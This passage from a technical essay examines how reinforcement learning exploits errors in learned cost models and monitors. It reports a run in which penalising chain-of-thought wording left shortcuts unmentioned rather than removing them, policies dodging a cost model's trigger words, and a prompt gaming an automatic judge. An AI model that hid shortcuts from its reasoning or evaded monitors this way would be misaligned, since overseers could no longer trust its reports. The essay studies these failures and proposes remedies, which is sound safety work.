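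Google measured a gap of this kind in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also acted on the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

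If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80, a drop of only about a tenth. The frequency of the words fell far more than that.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. The passage gives no figure for shortcuts in that run, so the 26 per cent rise may have come from ordinary training for reward.

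In the example's terms, the wording was the measured cost and the shortcuts were the true cost. Penalizing the wording made the two diverge. The quoted passage doesn't specify whether the penalty's weight was fixed or adaptive, so we can't tell from this result whether feedback control makes this kind of divergence better or worse.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the written reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview in about 8 per cent of training episodes, and that this was at least the second independent incident of its kind. A developer may therefore be penalizing a measurement that it meant to use only for monitoring.

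### How often learned cost models miss harm

Pandit and colleagues had experts check responses that a cost model had scored as safe. They used 1,000 prompts and the policies and cost models from both Safe RLHF and their own method, CS-RLHF.

| Policy | Cost model | Responses scored safe | Of these, judged unsafe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
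| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

If training had exploited a cost model's errors, one would expect that model to miss a larger share of the harm in the responses of the policy trained against it than in those of the other policy. The Safe RLHF cost model fits this pattern, but its percentages are based on only 8 and 13 responses. The CS-RLHF cost model shows the opposite pattern, since both cost models missed a larger share of the harm in the Safe RLHF policy's responses. This may be only because that policy gave more harmful responses.

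The test therefore gives no clear sign of exploitation, but it does show that exploitation was possible, because the CS-RLHF policy gave 56 harmful responses that its own cost model scored as safe. The experts checked only the finished policies, so their verdicts don't show whether such errors became more common during training.

The Safe RLHF cost model also reacts to particular words. It gave an unsafe rating to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues warn that harmful responses can pass as safe if they avoid the words that trigger the model. A policy could therefore reduce its measured cost by changing its vocabulary.

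In a case Wahi reports, a search over prompts found an instruction that made a model use an automatic judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. This case involved a reward and a revised prompt instead of a cost and a trained policy, so it supports only the premise that a measurement can improve greatly without an improvement in the work it measures.

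### Underestimated costs in robot tasks

A simulator can count past costs exactly, but training also relies on a network that predicts future costs. When these predictions are noisy, choosing the action with the lowest one tends to select an underestimate. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 10, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the ten predictions will average about 5.4. Training favours the action with this prediction, then uses the same low number to estimate costs for earlier situations.

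Wu and colleagues found this bias in soft actor-critic with an adjusted multiplier. They estimated the true cost by running the current policy for 100 episodes, and the network's predictions were far too low. The policies also satisfied the constraint poorly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent underestimation with both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, using 1,000 episodes for each check. Adding proportional and derivative terms does not remove an error in the network that predicts costs.

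The effect of a prediction error depends on where the algorithm uses the prediction. In the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues, λ responds to the average cost of actual episodes, so a violation that the network failed to predict still raises λ, and the error affects only the policy update. If the prediction also drives λ, as in the problem Wu and colleagues describe, λ can fall while the policy is over the limit.

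These experiments show that optimization favors policies that exploit errors in a cost estimate, even when no sensor is faulty. They do not show a robot learning to defeat its sensors, and researchers can still detect the violation from the exact count, which a language model's designers usually do not have.

### Remedies with experimental support

Developers can collect fresh labels on the current policy's responses and retrain the cost model, as in the three rounds of Safe RLHF, but that experiment did not isolate the effect of retraining. Pandit and colleagues tested a new cost model and a new training objective, separately and together, and the new cost model made responses safer with both the old and new objectives.

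Retraining may still leave other exploits. In the two-method example, if new labels close the loophole that loses 0.1 units of return per unit of cost, training may then find one that loses 0.2. Baum calls this a cat-and-mouse game and warns that with sufficiently capable systems, even one loss may be unacceptable.

The repairs do not have to close every loophole, however. They only have to make exploiting the measurement lose more return than satisfying the constraint. A loophole that loses 0.5 units of return is unattractive while real avoidance loses 0.4. This becomes more difficult as the limit gets stricter, because the policy has to give up increasingly valuable behaviour. If the next unit of real avoidance loses 0.6, the policy loses less return by using the loophole.

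An upper confidence bound guards against uncertain cost estimates. Wu and colleagues trained several networks on the same data from different starting weights, then replaced the estimated cost with

average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

If five networks predict 20, 22, 25, 28 and 30, the average is 25 and the standard deviation is 3.7. With k = 2, the bound is 32.4, so training treats the policy as exceeding a limit of 25. Wu and colleagues found that this corrected the underestimation and improved constraint satisfaction in their tests.

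The bound can also reduce the return because it rules out some feasible policies. Wu and colleagues therefore added the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian. The penalty keeps the policy near one solution, which gives the networks more data there, so their predictions move closer together and the bound moves toward the true cost. With the penalty and k = 0.5, the cost oscillated much less on two example tasks than with the bound alone.

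Disagreement between networks reveals only errors they do not share. If a faulty sensor makes all five networks predict 25 when the true cost is 60, the standard deviation is zero and the bound is 25. Language-model methods that take the cost model's score as given have the same limitation. Two examples are *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which constrains the average score with high confidence, and RAD, a later method that Chittepu and colleagues describe, which constrains the distribution of scores.

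Gao, Ding and colleagues instead store states in which the robot incurred a cost and add an extra cost to new states that resemble them. Their method, MICE, adjusts the weight on this extra cost to keep its cost predictions from being too high. They report far fewer constraint violations, with returns comparable to those of other methods. But MICE stores a state only if its measured cost is positive, so it cannot store hazards that the sensor misses.

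### Remedies that rest on reasoning

A second measurement not used in training can reveal a gap that the controller cannot detect, as Google's comparison of wording with solutions did in one run. Wahi argues more generally that reliable improvement requires evidence of quality independent of the optimized score, but supports this with analysis rather than new experiments on language models.

The second measurement should not share the first one's weaknesses. Two cost models trained on the same labels may fail to flag the same harmful responses. The second measurement also becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use it to choose controller gains or policies, because they are then optimizing against it too.

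The sample size limits how small a difference such a check can detect. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30, as assumed earlier, checking 20 episodes is enough to detect the gap of 35 in the example, but distinguishing a gap of 5 from zero at two standard errors would take about 150. For a language model, distinguishing a missed-harm rate of 6 per cent from one of 9 per cent would take more than 600 expert labels for each policy.

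Developers could stop training when the two measurements diverge by more than their noise, then return to an earlier policy and investigate. A rule based only on growing divergence would miss an exploit already present in the reference model, so developers should also compare the two measurements before training starts. None of the experiments described here tested such a stopping rule on a cost measurement.

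A stricter limit can compensate for an error of known size. In the example, if the measurement misses at most 20 units, lowering the limit from 25 to 5 reduces the true cost from 45 to 25. If the measurement can miss any amount, the true cost remains 60 at every limit.

A cap on λ limits the pressure to exploit the measurement and can make a failure visible. With a cap of 0.3 and a measurement that can miss at most 20 units, the penalty is never large enough to make real avoidance worthwhile, so the measured cost stays at 40 and the true cost at 60. The true cost is higher than the 45 reached without a cap, but the measured cost now stays above the limit, so a designer can see that something is wrong. If the measurement can miss any amount, the cap has no effect because λ settles at 0.1, below the cap.

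Designers could also train against the worst true cost consistent with the measurement, adapting the approach Liu and colleagues tested on rewards. One version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and calculates the worst-case weights. For costs, these weights could show designers which kinds of harm the policy might be causing unnoticed. The method's known weaknesses would carry over to costs. The correlation would be uncertain, and there would be no guarantee outside the reference policy's situations.
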